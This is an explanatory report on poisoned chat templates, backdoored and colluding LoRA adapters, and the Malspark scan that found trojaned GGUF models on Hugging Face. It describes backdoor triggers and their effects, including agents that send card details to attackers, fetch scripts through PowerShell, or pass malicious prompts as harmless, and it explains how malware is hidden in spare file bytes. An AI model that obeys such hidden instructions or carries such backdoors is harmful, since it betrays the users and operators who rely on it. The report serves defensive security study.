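Fogel and colleagues also compared four programs for running models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. They used only three of the 18 models, and the results differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5 percent on average. This would be expected if all four programs run the template supplied with the model.

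These success rates mostly reflect how well models obey system messages, which developers train them to do. The researchers found that models better at following instructions were generally easier to misuse in this way, though they do not claim to have shown that one causes the other. If this pattern holds, newer models may be more exposed.

The attack can do more damage when a model controls tools. In four trials, a web-browsing agent running on a poisoned copy of Qwen3-14B bought goods from a mock shop. Each time, the agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. Four trials are few, but the researchers also ran AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. With the trigger present, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61 and 69 percent of cases. A third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19 percent, often because it focused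 on the user's request or ran out of space for its reasoning. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8 percent. A defense that marks off untrusted text from emails and web pages had no measurable effect, because the hidden instruction came from the template.

### The Malspark scan

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün's Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives the number with GGUF files as 226,310. The scanner read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup, and also looked for data hidden elsewhere in the GGUF files. It found five malicious repositories, published by two accounts:

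| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious repositories | 2 | 3, with identical models |
| Upload dates | November 22 and 24 | November 21 and 22 |
| Trigger | None: the template affects every reply | "What is" in the user's latest message |
| Hidden instruction | Begin the reply with a certain command | Use the agent's command-line tool to download and run a script |
| What has to happen next | The user runs the command on Windows | The model obeys, and the agent has permission to run commands |
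| Downloads by November 27 | 1,946 | 482 |

All five repositories advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, meaning models altered to stop refusing requests. Users of such models, like people looking for an unusual adapter, often have to rely on an unknown supplier.

The Mir2k files had ordinary templates at first. On November 26 the account replaced both templates twice in about nine hours. The new templates instructed the model to begin each answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool. Running the command would extract a Windows program called "ollie" from the model file and start it. Ollie could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Anyone who inspected the templates on November 25 would have found nothing wrong, and only users who had pinned that revision would have kept the harmless templates.

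The stolen-password program was in the file from the beginning. A GGUF file starts with a header and a table that gives the position and size of each matrix, and the matrices follow. Programs that run the model read only those positions. Let L be the length of the file, d the point where the data section begins, and oᵢ and sᵢ the position and size of matrix i within that section. The file contains unused bytes at the end if

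L > d + max(oᵢ + sᵢ)

A few such bytes may be padding, but ollie took up about 11 megabytes. One Mir2k file contained ollie in plain form followed by half a megabyte of filler, and the other contained a compressed copy without a recognizable file signature. Antivirus and pickle scanners flagged nothing. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, a limit that many full models exceed. The attacker could not have used the same hiding place in a safetensors file because, according to Düzgün, the safetensors loader rejects any file whose listed matrices don't fill it exactly.

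The five repositories were downloaded 2,428 times, but KIberblick says the number of infected computers is unknown. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 got the hidden program without the instruction that would lead them to run it. Later users still had to copy a strange command from the top of an answer, because loading the file alone infected nobody. The timdedid models could do harm only through an agent with access to PowerShell, and Düzgün could not recover the script they were meant to fetch.

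Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within days. By then, according to Faisal, the download count had reached 2,807. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama on November 29, with 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed from the hash that it was the same file.

### What the scan could not find

Like the hub's own scanners, the scan did not prompt any of the models, so it could not detect a backdoor in the weights. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, can also rebuild a suspicious file without its hidden data, but this would not remove a backdoor in the weights, which it leaves unchanged. The count of five repositories in 3.27 million therefore covers only one kind of attack that one tool could recognize, and it does not estimate how many models on the hub are backdoored.

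The number of malicious templates found depends on the method and date of the search. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examined roughly 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026 and found no malicious templates. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 GGUF models, found 24 dangerous ones, of which 20 tried to run code and four manipulated the model's answers. One of the four inserted a link into the conversation and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions. The *Canary* page calls its findings "review prompts, not verdicts", and the repository with the hidden link had "test" in its name, so some of these templates may have been experiments.

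### The exposure of adapter users

The five malicious models and all those Fogel and colleagues tested were full models. Nobody seems to have published a success rate for templates in adapter repositories, or counted how many of these repositories contain one.

Some adapter repositories include a chat template among their optional tokenizer files. In safetensors repositories, the template is usually in tokenizer_config.json or a separate chat_template.jinja file. A program built on Transformers loads the tokenizer separately from the adapter, and the programmer chooses which repository to load it from. A malicious template in the adapter's repository has no effect if the program uses the base model's tokenizer. If the program uses the adapter's tokenizer, which can be necessary when the adapter was trained with new markers, the template processes every prompt.

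The danger is greater once someone merges an adapter into a base model and publishes the result as a GGUF file. The file normally includes a chat template, which whoever made the file could have changed. Fogel found that local programs such as LM Studio load these templates automatically. Someone who checked the original adapter repository may therefore still get a poisoned template from a converted copy.

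### Comparing a template with the original

Users and hubs can find these additions by extracting the template from a downloaded file and comparing it, line by line, with the one in the base model's official repository. The backdoors that Fogel and colleagues built added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long, and a comparison would show those lines immediately. In the lighthouse example, a reader would see both the trigger word and the request for cinnamon.

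There are also few enough templates for people to review. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, because most uploaders reuse an existing one. One person spending ten minutes on each could read them all in about 520 hours. Software can shorten the list. Hodgkinson downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, removed duplicates and was left with about 50 templates worth reading.

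A template can differ from the original for harmless reasons. Companies add their own standing instructions, and people who convert models make changes for particular programs. Fogel and colleagues consider it impractical to compare every template on a hub with its original, because this would flag all of these changes. They suggest looking instead for templates that search the user's message for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. An attacker could evade this check by encoding the phrase or splitting up the logic. These methods would work less well against a person comparing the two files, because unexplained encoded text in a template is itself suspicious.

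In 2025 Fogel found that Hugging Face's page displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in a more popular compressed version. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio said users were responsible for choosing trustworthy models. Neither had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, although Hugging Face did remove the Malspark models once they became known.

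A user who doesn't want to judge whether a template is safe can replace it. ThreatRoundup recommends having the program use a reviewed template instead of the one in the file, which removes any hidden instruction and leaves the model's abilities intact. Users can't do the same with an adapter's weights, because nobody can read a trigger in them and replacing them means giving up the adapter.

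## What adapter weights have been made to do

Replacing a chat template removes any instruction hidden in it, but all the behaviors trained into the adapter's weights remain. Users download the adapter for some of these behaviors, while others surprise them and sometimes even the person who trained it.

An advertised change is one the uploader describes and the user wants, as with an adapter offered as "uncensored". An accidental change is a side effect that neither intended, as when a programming adapter also makes the model more willing to help with crimes. A concealed change, such as a backdoor, is one the uploader knows about and hides. The weights don't show which kind a change is. An adapter that stops a model from refusing requests makes an advertised change if its model card mentions this, but a concealed one if the card only describes better cooking advice.

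*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides changes by whether a trigger controls them. This division is more useful to someone testing a model. A general loss of refusals can show up when the tester asks a few hundred harmful questions, whatever the uploader intended, but finding a backdoor requires the trigger.

### Advertised changes

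Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published at least 3,471 uncensored models on Hugging Face, not counting compressed copies, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Training a LoRA adapter to comply with requests is one of several ways to make them. 10a Labs searched for keywords and had GPT-5 classify the results, so the count probably reflects how uploaders describe their models more than how the models behave.

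A modified model can differ less from the original than its label suggests. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public fine-tuned models with the models they came from. One of them, a full model listed as "Abliterated", was a version of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct altered to remove its refusals. Its safety score, defined as 100 minus the average percentage of unsafe answers across five sets of harmful prompts, was only 1.9 points lower than the original's. It also refused harmless requests slightly more often than the original, although one would expect it to refuse less often. The alteration may not have worked very well.

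Han and Takahashi also made adapters with the opposite purpose, strengthening refusals. They recorded a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and calculated the average difference, which gave them a direction v, scaled to length 1, associated with refusing. The adapter's update to a matrix W is

sBA = λv(vᵀW)

B is the single column v, A is the single row vᵀW, and the scaling factor s is λ, so the adapter has rank 1. For any input x, the adapted matrix gives an output whose component along v is

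vᵀ(W + λvvᵀW)x = (1 + λ)vᵀWx

With λ = 0.2, the main setting for small models, each adapted matrix produces 20 percent more output in the refusal direction. The adapter raised the Llama models' safety scores by about 8.5 points on average. A change with the opposite sign weakens refusals, so an adapter of rank one, the lowest possible, can either strengthen or weaken them.

### Accidental changes

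Several models in the same comparison lost more safety than the abliterated one, although their makers had apparently wanted something else:

| Model | Purpose | Change in safety score | Change in acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated (from Llama 3.2 1B) | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| code-instruct (from Llama 3.2 1B) | Programming | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (from Llama 3.2 1B) | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
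| Vikhr-Instruct (from Llama 3.2 1B) | Following instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder (from Qwen3 1.7B) | Programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software functions | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Sushi-Coder had the largest loss of safety in the table. Qwen3-1.7B-FC became much safer by this measure, but it also accepted far fewer harmless requests, so the gain probably came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

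The Llama models lost an average of 4.9 points. That average includes the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions and which is therefore not a fine-tuned version of the Instruct model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, included some that were deliberately unsafe, and did not limit themselves to LoRA. Their results show that accidental losses happen to models on the hub, but not how often they happen to adapters.

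In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters using only harmless data. They trained adapters for each of four models on each of five datasets, including school mathematics and science questions, and tried four LoRA settings for each pair. After each of five passes through the data, they asked the adapted model 1,840 unsafe questions and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

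Safety usually fell during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered. By the end, the average rate of harmful answers had risen only for Llama 3.2 1B. It was about the same as at the start for the two models with eight billion weights, and lower for Qwen3 4B. Two uploaders could therefore train on the same harmless data, describe it truthfully, and publish adapters that differ in safety because one stopped training earlier.

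Some of the apparent harm came from misclassified answers. Models with adapters trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions often answered unsafe questions with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe. Answering "B" to a request for help with a crime shows a loss of ability, but it doesn't help anyone commit the crime. The same error may have exaggerated Sushi-Coder's loss of safety, because Han and Takahashi also used language models as judges and Sushi-Coder's score for knowledge and reasoning fell by 16.9 points.

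*RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a safer way to fine-tune, reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found little lasting change using the same Llama model and the same mathematics problems. Differences in the length of training, the test questions or the judge could explain the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends training and testing several times before drawing conclusions about a method, because single results are unreliable. Someone choosing an adapter can't assume it is safe just because its training data was harmless, but they only need to repeat the testing, since the weights are already fixed.

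### Early backdoored adapters

In 2024 Liu and colleagues built a backdoor into a programming adapter for Llama-2-7B, designed to make the model mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. Examples of this behavior amounting to 1 or 2 percent of the adapter's ordinary training data were enough to create the backdoor. The share of answers about OpenAI that mentioned Amazon rose from 0 to 85 percent. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the backdoored adapter scored 0.194, compared with 0.198 for a clean adapter and 0.174 for the base model.

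A second backdoor made the model negative about Joe Biden. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average positivity of its answers about him fell from 73 to 30. This adapter scored 0.22 on the coding benchmark MBPP, higher than the clean one, so a user choosing by that score would have picked the backdoored adapter.

*The Philosopher's Stone* by Dong, Xue and colleagues (2025) describes TrojanPlugin, an attack on tool-using models. The researchers attached a backdoored adapter to a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights that could run commands on a computer. The trigger was a request to install a common programming tool. In the most successful version, the model responded to 86 of 100 rewordings of that request with a working command that downloaded and ran a script. It did so for none of 100 unrelated requests. The researchers used a harmless script in place of an attacker's.

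Dong and colleagues also backdoored a medical adapter for ChatGLM2, a Chinese model. After training on 100 poisoned examples among roughly 10,000, it recommended a fictitious company's drug in more than 92.5 percent of cases when the trigger was present. But when the researchers tried to make LLaMA send phishing emails, their new method failed, and an older one succeeded at most 63 percent of the time.

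These experiments needed little money or equipment. Dong and colleagues built the command-running backdoor with one consumer graphics card. For another version of the attack, they paid less than $20 per dataset to have GPT-3.5 rewrite the poisoned examples in more natural language.

### Reusing other people's adapters

Training a new backdoored adapter for every task would still take time. In the LoRATK paper, Liu and colleagues avoided this by merging one backdoor-only adapter into many useful ones, then measured how well the backdoor and the useful ability each worked after merging. The backdoors made the model comply with dangerous requests, give hostile answers or refuse to help. Preparing the backdoor's training data cost less than $1.

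The results for one of the methods they recommend, applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were:

| Task | Useful adapter alone | With the backdoor merged in | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Programming | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |

The adapter kept most of its usefulness on the first two tasks, but lost about a fifth of its programming score. The losses also depended on which parts of the model the useful adapter changed. For one uncommon type, the common-sense score fell from about 87 to 76 percent.

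The researchers also tried a cruder method, continuing to train a useful common-sense adapter on backdoor examples. The backdoor worked almost every time, but the adapter's score on its original task fell to 41.3 percent, below the 70.4 percent the base model scored without any adapter. This made the problem much easier to notice, and anyone who downloaded the adapter for that task would probably have deleted it.

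In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor attack on six adapters that other people had published. They didn't have the original training data, so they used a language model to write suitable prompts and recorded each adapter's answers. They then trained a poisoned adapter on these prompts and answers, mixed with backdoor examples. Finally, they merged it with the original adapter, keeping more of the original weights where their measurements showed that the task depended on them.

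| Public adapter's task | Original task score | Score with backdoor | Backdoor success rate | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether text is safe | 0.931 | 0.954 | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| General conversation | 0.830 | 0.816 | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Masking personal information | 0.957 | 0.963 | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Medical questions | 0.649 | 0.643 | 67.1% | 33.8% |
| Satirical news in Russian (lower is better) | 2.334 | 2.172 | 94.0% | 13.8% |
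| Writing database queries | 0.936 | 0.931 | 94.5% | 25.8% |

Three of the six backdoored adapters became slightly better at their original tasks, and the other three lost less than two points out of 100. When the trigger was present, the safety judge labeled malicious text as safe, and the masking adapter exposed the personal information it was supposed to hide.

The last column shows how often the hidden behavior appeared without the trigger. The medical adapter, for example, was supposed to recommend a certain brand of medication only when a prompt mentioned a basketball player, so recommending it at any other time was a false trigger. Chen and colleagues found that false triggers became rarer as prompts became less similar to the real trigger, so a rate of one in three in the table may correspond to a much lower rate in everyday use. If it doesn't, a patient user would have a fair chance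 of seeing the unwanted behavior, even without knowing what causes it.

Chen and colleagues also tried the merging method from *The Philosopher's Stone* on four of these adapters. It succeeded in 21 to 64 percent of attempts, far below the best results Dong and colleagues reported with their own adapters. A backdoor that works well in one experiment may be unreliable when merged into a different adapter. Li and colleagues also found that attack success depended heavily on the model, and that some weight-editing attacks designed for older models had less effect on current ones.

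### A backdoor from 25 examples

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how many poisoned examples an attacker needs to backdoor an adapter. The adapter's task was to detect prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into the text a model reads. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard. The backdoor was meant to make the adapter call a malicious prompt harmless if the prompt began with this phrase.

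The training set had 546 ordinary examples. Lelle added different numbers of poisoned ones and trained adapters for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

| Poisoned examples | Malicious prompts accepted when the trigger was present | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |

The backdoor had almost no effect with ten examples and worked every time with 25, about 4 percent of the training set. The rows for 15 and 20 examples are averages over three training runs, and the others come from single runs. Qwen2.5 7B, a larger model, learned the backdoor from fewer examples. With five, it accepted 58 percent of the malicious prompts, and by 15 the attack worked nearly every time. These small numbers make it more plausible that an honest publisher could pick up a backdoor from a few planted posts, as in the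 cooking adapter's case.

The backdoor also responded to variations on the exact phrase. References to other RFC documents set it off 96 percent of the time on average, while similar-looking references to other kinds of standards did so 17 percent of the time. On Llama 3.2 1B, an adapter trained on the same examples reacted to almost any opening that began with the word "per". An attacker may therefore not know exactly what will set off a backdoor until training has finished.

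Lelle could identify most of the poisoned adapters in these experiments, but how reliably the methods worked depended on the base model and the test phrases. A wrong answer was easy to define because the adapters had a narrow task with two possible answers. It would be harder to define for an adapter that gives cooking advice or holds conversations.

### What a quick trial can reveal

Most people who try an adapter compare it with the base model to see whether it helps. In the LoRATK experiment, this comparison would have shown common-sense reasoning scores improving from 70.4 to 84.8 percent. Users could have noticed that the score was 2.7 points below the clean adapter's only by testing the clean adapter too, which they would have had no reason to do.

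Even with the clean adapter to compare, small losses disappear among ordinary random variation. Lelle's test set has 116 prompts. For a model that answers 95.7 percent correctly, the standard error is

√(0.957 × 0.043 / 116) ≈ 0.019

or about two percentage points. A difference of one or two points between a clean and a backdoored adapter is therefore no evidence of tampering. A larger benchmark would measure the difference more precisely, but it still wouldn't contain the trigger unless somebody had put it there.

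Attackers who start from a popular adapter also avoid the hardest part of publishing one, which is making something people want. They can copy its model card and repeat its test results, which will still be accurate to within a few points. Comparing the two adapters' hashes wouldn't expose the backdoor, because harmless changes alter the hash too.

### Backdoored adapters outside research

Researchers built the backdoored adapters in all five of these studies. Before publishing their 2025 paper, Dong and colleagues told Hugging Face about their findings. On the company's recommendation, they also checked reports on a platform where people disclose security vulnerabilities, and found none about a backdoored adapter. They could only have found cases that someone had already reported, because they did not test the adapters on the hub.

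The malicious repositories that security companies described in 2026 relied on scripts, pickle files, other code or chat templates. None of those reports identified a backdoor that an attacker had trained into a shared adapter's weights.

Attackers may prefer methods that are easier than backdooring an adapter. A script can steal passwords and cryptocurrency within seconds, whereas a backdoored adapter causes harm only if it receives the right prompt and the user acts on the answer or the model has permission to run commands. Someone who wants to influence answers can write a chat template in a few minutes without training anything. People who want a model to help with harmful tasks can download one that is openly described as doing so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their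 safeguards, and some specifically for malicious tasks.

It is also possible that such adapters exist and nobody has been able to recognize them. The hub's scanners and the Malspark search don't run the models, and Chen and colleagues point out that no official body inspects or certifies LoRA adapters. Suppose that k backdoored adapters are on the hub, and that each independently has a probability d of someone discovering and reporting it. The chance of there being no reports at all is

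(1 − d)ᵏ

If each backdoored adapter had a 1 in 20 chance of being reported, 100 of them would almost certainly have led to at least one report. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the probability of no reports would be 90 percent. Both values are invented, but the lower one seems more realistic for a backdoor whose trigger is rare and whose output looks ordinary.

The preference for easier methods explains the behavior of thieves well, since they have succeeded with code and have little reason to change. It explains less well why someone who wants to promote a product or damage a politician's reputation over a long period would avoid a weight-level backdoor, which, unlike a chat template, leaves no readable evidence. The known attacks can't settle whether attackers avoid these backdoors, because they are also the kinds of attack that existing tools can find. Until someone tests the behavior of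 a large sample of public adapters, the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

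## Whether safe adapters stay safe when combined

Testing adapters separately doesn't show how they will behave together. Researchers have built pairs of adapters that refuse harmful requests when used separately but comply with them when combined. Even if every public adapter had passed a test on its own, users would still run combinations that nobody had tried. For example, someone might stack an adapter for medical questions with one for a friendlier tone, or add an adapter to a model that already has a stranger's adapter merged into it.

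### Adding two adapters to one model

When a user applies two adapters to the same matrix W, each contributes its own correction:

W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Merging saves this sum as the new weights. A program can instead load the adapters side by side, keep W unchanged, and add both corrections to the output each time the model processes an input x:

W′x = Wx + s₁B₁A₁x + s₂B₂A₂x

The two methods give the same answers apart from rounding errors, so keeping the files separate doesn't make a combination safer. A server such as vLLM normally applies only one adapter to each request, so it isn't combining them.

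In weighted mixing, the user multiplies each correction by a chosen coefficient, such as 0.5, before adding it. Some merging methods also alter the corrections first. TIES, for example, drops the smallest changes and resolves cases where one adapter raises a weight and another lowers it.

The corrections add up neatly, but their effects on behavior may not, because a language model has steps between its matrices that respond unevenly to their input. Consider a single unit that receives a number x and outputs max(0, x − 1.5). It outputs 0 until x exceeds 1.5. Suppose that x is 0 in the base model for a certain prompt, and that each of two adapters adds 1 to it:

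| Adapters in use | x | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Either one alone | 1 | 0 |
| Both at full strength | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both at half strength | 1 | 0 |

Someone who tests each adapter separately sees no change in the output and would wrongly predict that the pair has no effect. The effect also depends on the coefficients, and disappears when the pair is applied at half strength. Combining adapters can also hide a problem that one of them causes alone. If one adapter adds 2 to x and another subtracts 1, the output is 0.5 with the first adapter alone but 0 with both.

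Checking that adapters change different weights wouldn't be enough to show that they are safe to combine. For example, if a unit outputs max(0, x + y − 1.5) and x and y start at 0, one adapter can add 1 to x and another can add 1 to y. Either adapter alone leaves the output at 0, but together they raise it to 0.5. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes a related problem in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. One fine-tuned version classified prompts as harmful or harmless, and the other refused harmful prompts. Their weight changes were nearly orthogonal (they pointed in almost unrelated directions), but when the two versions were merged, the refusals overwrote the ability to recognize harm.

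### Components that are harmful only together

Early research looked at merges with an obviously bad component. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that merging an unsafe model with safe ones can make the result unsafe. A user could avoid that problem by testing each component and rejecting the bad one.

That precaution fails against the adapters in *Colluding LoRA* (2026). One made a model write in the style of Shakespeare, and the other made it better at math problems. Each did what it was advertised to do and, when used alone, left the model's refusals almost intact. Qwen2.5 7B complied with none of the test's harmful requests when either adapter was loaded alone. With both loaded, it complied with 100 percent according to one automated judge and 91.1 percent according to another. Llama 3 8B complied with 98.2 percent when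 both were loaded.

The combination itself acted as the trigger, so no special word or phrase was necessary. The model still answered ordinary questions normally. Merging either adapter with an unrelated programming adapter left the refusals mostly intact, so merging in general was not the cause.

Success rates were highest on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that also supplied the training examples, though the test used different requests. They were lower on HarmBench, a separate and harder collection. The attack also requires someone to load both adapters. An uploader could encourage this by presenting them as a set, but a user who combines only one of them with other people's adapters would probably never see the effect.

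Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, tried a similar attack, TrojanMerge, on pairs of full models. They altered both models in each pair, then measured the share of AdvBench requests that produced a harmful answer:

| Model family | First model alone, before → after alteration | Second model alone, before → after alteration | Original models merged | Altered models merged |
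|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% → 26.3% | 8.1% → 29.0% | 1.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% → 23.3% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mistral | 25.0% → 23.1% | 21.9% → 26.2% | 24.0% | 85.4% |

Three of the six altered models gave harmful answers over 20 points more often than the originals, although the researchers describe them as about as safe. The altered models also lost between 5 and 16 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Anyone comparing them with the originals would have had good reason to be suspicious, so this attack is less well hidden than the one in *Colluding LoRA*.

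The merging settings mattered as much as they do in the toy example. The attack had little effect when the merge applied the models' changes at 40 percent strength or less, and became much stronger at around 60 percent. Giving one Mistral model 90 percent of the weight reduced the share of harmful answers to 46.9 percent. Except when studying a particular setting, the researchers used whichever settings produced the highest share of harmful answers, so the table's last column shows the attack at its most effective.

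Li and colleagues also tried Hammoud and colleagues' remedy, which uses safety examples to choose the merging coefficients. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two altered models. Li's team counts this as a failure because the result is hardly a merge. But a user who saw such lopsided coefficients would at least have a warning that the two models don't combine well.

### Ordinary combinations

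*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every possible pair of five models fine-tuned for different tasks, ten pairs in all. No attacker had designed the models to work together. The merged models almost never complied when given AdvBench's harmful requests directly. Ten pairs are too few to show how often safe models accidentally become unsafe when merged, but the result gives no reason to think that they usually do.

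Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, examined how much the outcome depends on the base model. They made 120 merged models using four merging methods and five strengths. Each merge added one set of changes to a base model, from either a harmless math adapter or an "uncensored" model, so the study did not test pairs of adapters. They counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed that it was.

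| Base model | Harmful answers before merging | With the math adapter | With the uncensored model's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 51–65% across both kinds of merge | 51–65% across both kinds of merge |

The apparent improvement from the math adapter was mostly a scoring error involving requests for copyrighted text. The Mistral result is more important because a harmless adapter made that model less safe, almost as much as the uncensored changes did. Mistral refused fewer harmful requests to begin with, and Ma and colleagues suggest that its weaker safety training was easier to erode. A test of an adapter on one base model may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on another.

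Ordinary combinations of adapters can damage a model's abilities more clearly than its safety. When Aharon and colleagues added four audited adapters to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at full strength, the model's score on the HumanEval programming test fell from 62.8 to 44.5 percent. With the adapters at half strength, it scored 56.1 percent, and its GSM8K math score was almost the same as without any adapters. This mixture did not include the damaging Llama 3 adapter.

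### What stacking strangers' adapters gains

Users might accept these risks if combining public adapters brought a large benefit, but Liu and colleagues found only a small benefit in average scores in their merging study. They used the same 100 examples of each task to tune the coefficients and to train the new adapter.

| Added to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
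| 30 randomly chosen public adapters, equally weighted | 49.6% |
| 30 selected public adapters, with tuned coefficients | 65.2% |
| One new adapter | 65.7% |
| The new adapter and selected public adapters, with tuned coefficients | 67.5% |
| The new adapter and adapters filled with random numbers, with tuned coefficients | 67.2% |

Adding the public adapters to the new one raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but adding random numbers instead raised it by 1.5. The public adapters' contents therefore accounted for about 0.3 points of the gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra adapters work mainly as regularization, which means they keep the model from fitting too closely to its few training examples.

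Even the benefit from closely related adapters depended on having the most relevant ones. As the researchers removed these from a pool they had trained on the other test tasks, performance fell until it nearly matched that of random numbers. Someone who finds an adapter for almost exactly their task may benefit from it, but adding 29 others is unlikely to help much.

The study is less informative about people who stack adapters to get several features at once, such as cooking advice in a pirate's voice. It measured accuracy on one task at a time, and a user who wants a particular voice may not have 100 examples to train it on.

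Each additional adapter also brings its own risk. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *RogueMerge*, describe merging as giving outsiders "direct write access to model weights". If each adapter independently has a probability p of containing a backdoor, the probability that at least one of n adapters contains one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 adapters contained a backdoor (an invented figure), a mixture of 30 would have about a 3 percent chance of including one. Some backdoors would stop working in the mixture, but the LoRATK experiments showed that others can survive merging. A user with 100 good examples can get most of the benefit without this risk by training one adapter on them.

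### Testing every pair or testing one combination

A hub that wanted to rule out harmful pairs would have to test far more combinations than adapters. The number of pairs among N adapters is

N(N − 1) / 2

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has roughly 1,000 adapters available, and 1,000 adapters can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Each new upload would add at least 1,000 pairs. A pair that is safe at one strength may also be unsafe at another.

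*Colluding LoRA* calls exhaustive testing computationally intractable, which is true of testing every possible group of adapters but not necessarily every pair. Putting 500 harmful requests to each of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 adapters, at one second per answer, would take about 69,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $139,000 at $2 an hour. A large hub could pay that for one popular base model. For 10,000 adapters, the cost would be close to $14 million. The hub could save most of this money by testing only likely pairs, such as adapters from the same account or those whose model cards recommend using them together.

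A user could detect the problem with the pair of adapters in *Colluding LoRA* by testing only the combination they will run. Loading both adapters and asking a few ordinary harmful questions would reveal it within minutes. The result would remain valid as long as the user kept the same base model, adapter files, coefficients and merging method.

Testing the combined model is less effective if its backdoor also needs a conventional trigger. In 2025, *From Purity to Peril* described components that seem harmless separately but form a backdoored model when merged. According to *Colluding LoRA*, that backdoor still needs a trigger in the prompt. Testing the merged model without the trigger reveals no more about the backdoor than testing an ordinary backdoored adapter without its trigger.

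A fixed list of harmful requests can also make a model look safer than it is if other people will use it and may try to get around its refusals. Ma and colleagues took merged models that had seemed safe and tested them with publicly known methods for getting around refusals. Merges of Qwen2.5 7B with the math adapter gave harmful answers in 66 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 24 percent for similar merges of Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the weakness came from Qwen itself rather than from merging, but testing with direct requests alone would have missed it either way.

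Some systems choose a combination of adapters for each question, so there is no single combination to test. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) presents one that weights the chosen adapters by relevance. On unfamiliar kinds of task, combining three adapters worked considerably better than using only the best match. But the next question may produce a combination that nobody has run before. An operator could limit the system to ten approved adapters and fix the weights for each group of three. Testing all 120 possible groups would then be practical, although the system could no longer use the hub's other adapters.

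## Why inspecting weights cannot prove that no trigger exists

An operator who tests all 120 groups of three adapters learns how the model answers the test questions with each group loaded. To rule out a backdoor, the operator would need to know how it answers every possible question, including one that contains a phrase only an attacker knows. Inspecting the weights cannot prove that no such trigger phrase exists, even though the weights determine every answer.

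### Detection, evidence and certification

Detection means flagging backdoored adapters, and researchers judge a detector by its error rate on a set of test adapters. Evidence is anything that should change a user's estimate of the chance that an adapter has a backdoor, such as a clean result from a good detector. Certification is a guarantee that no possible prompt will trigger a backdoor. The detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) classified every adapter in its test correctly, but this does not guarantee that it will be right about the next one, so a clean result from it does not certify an adapter.

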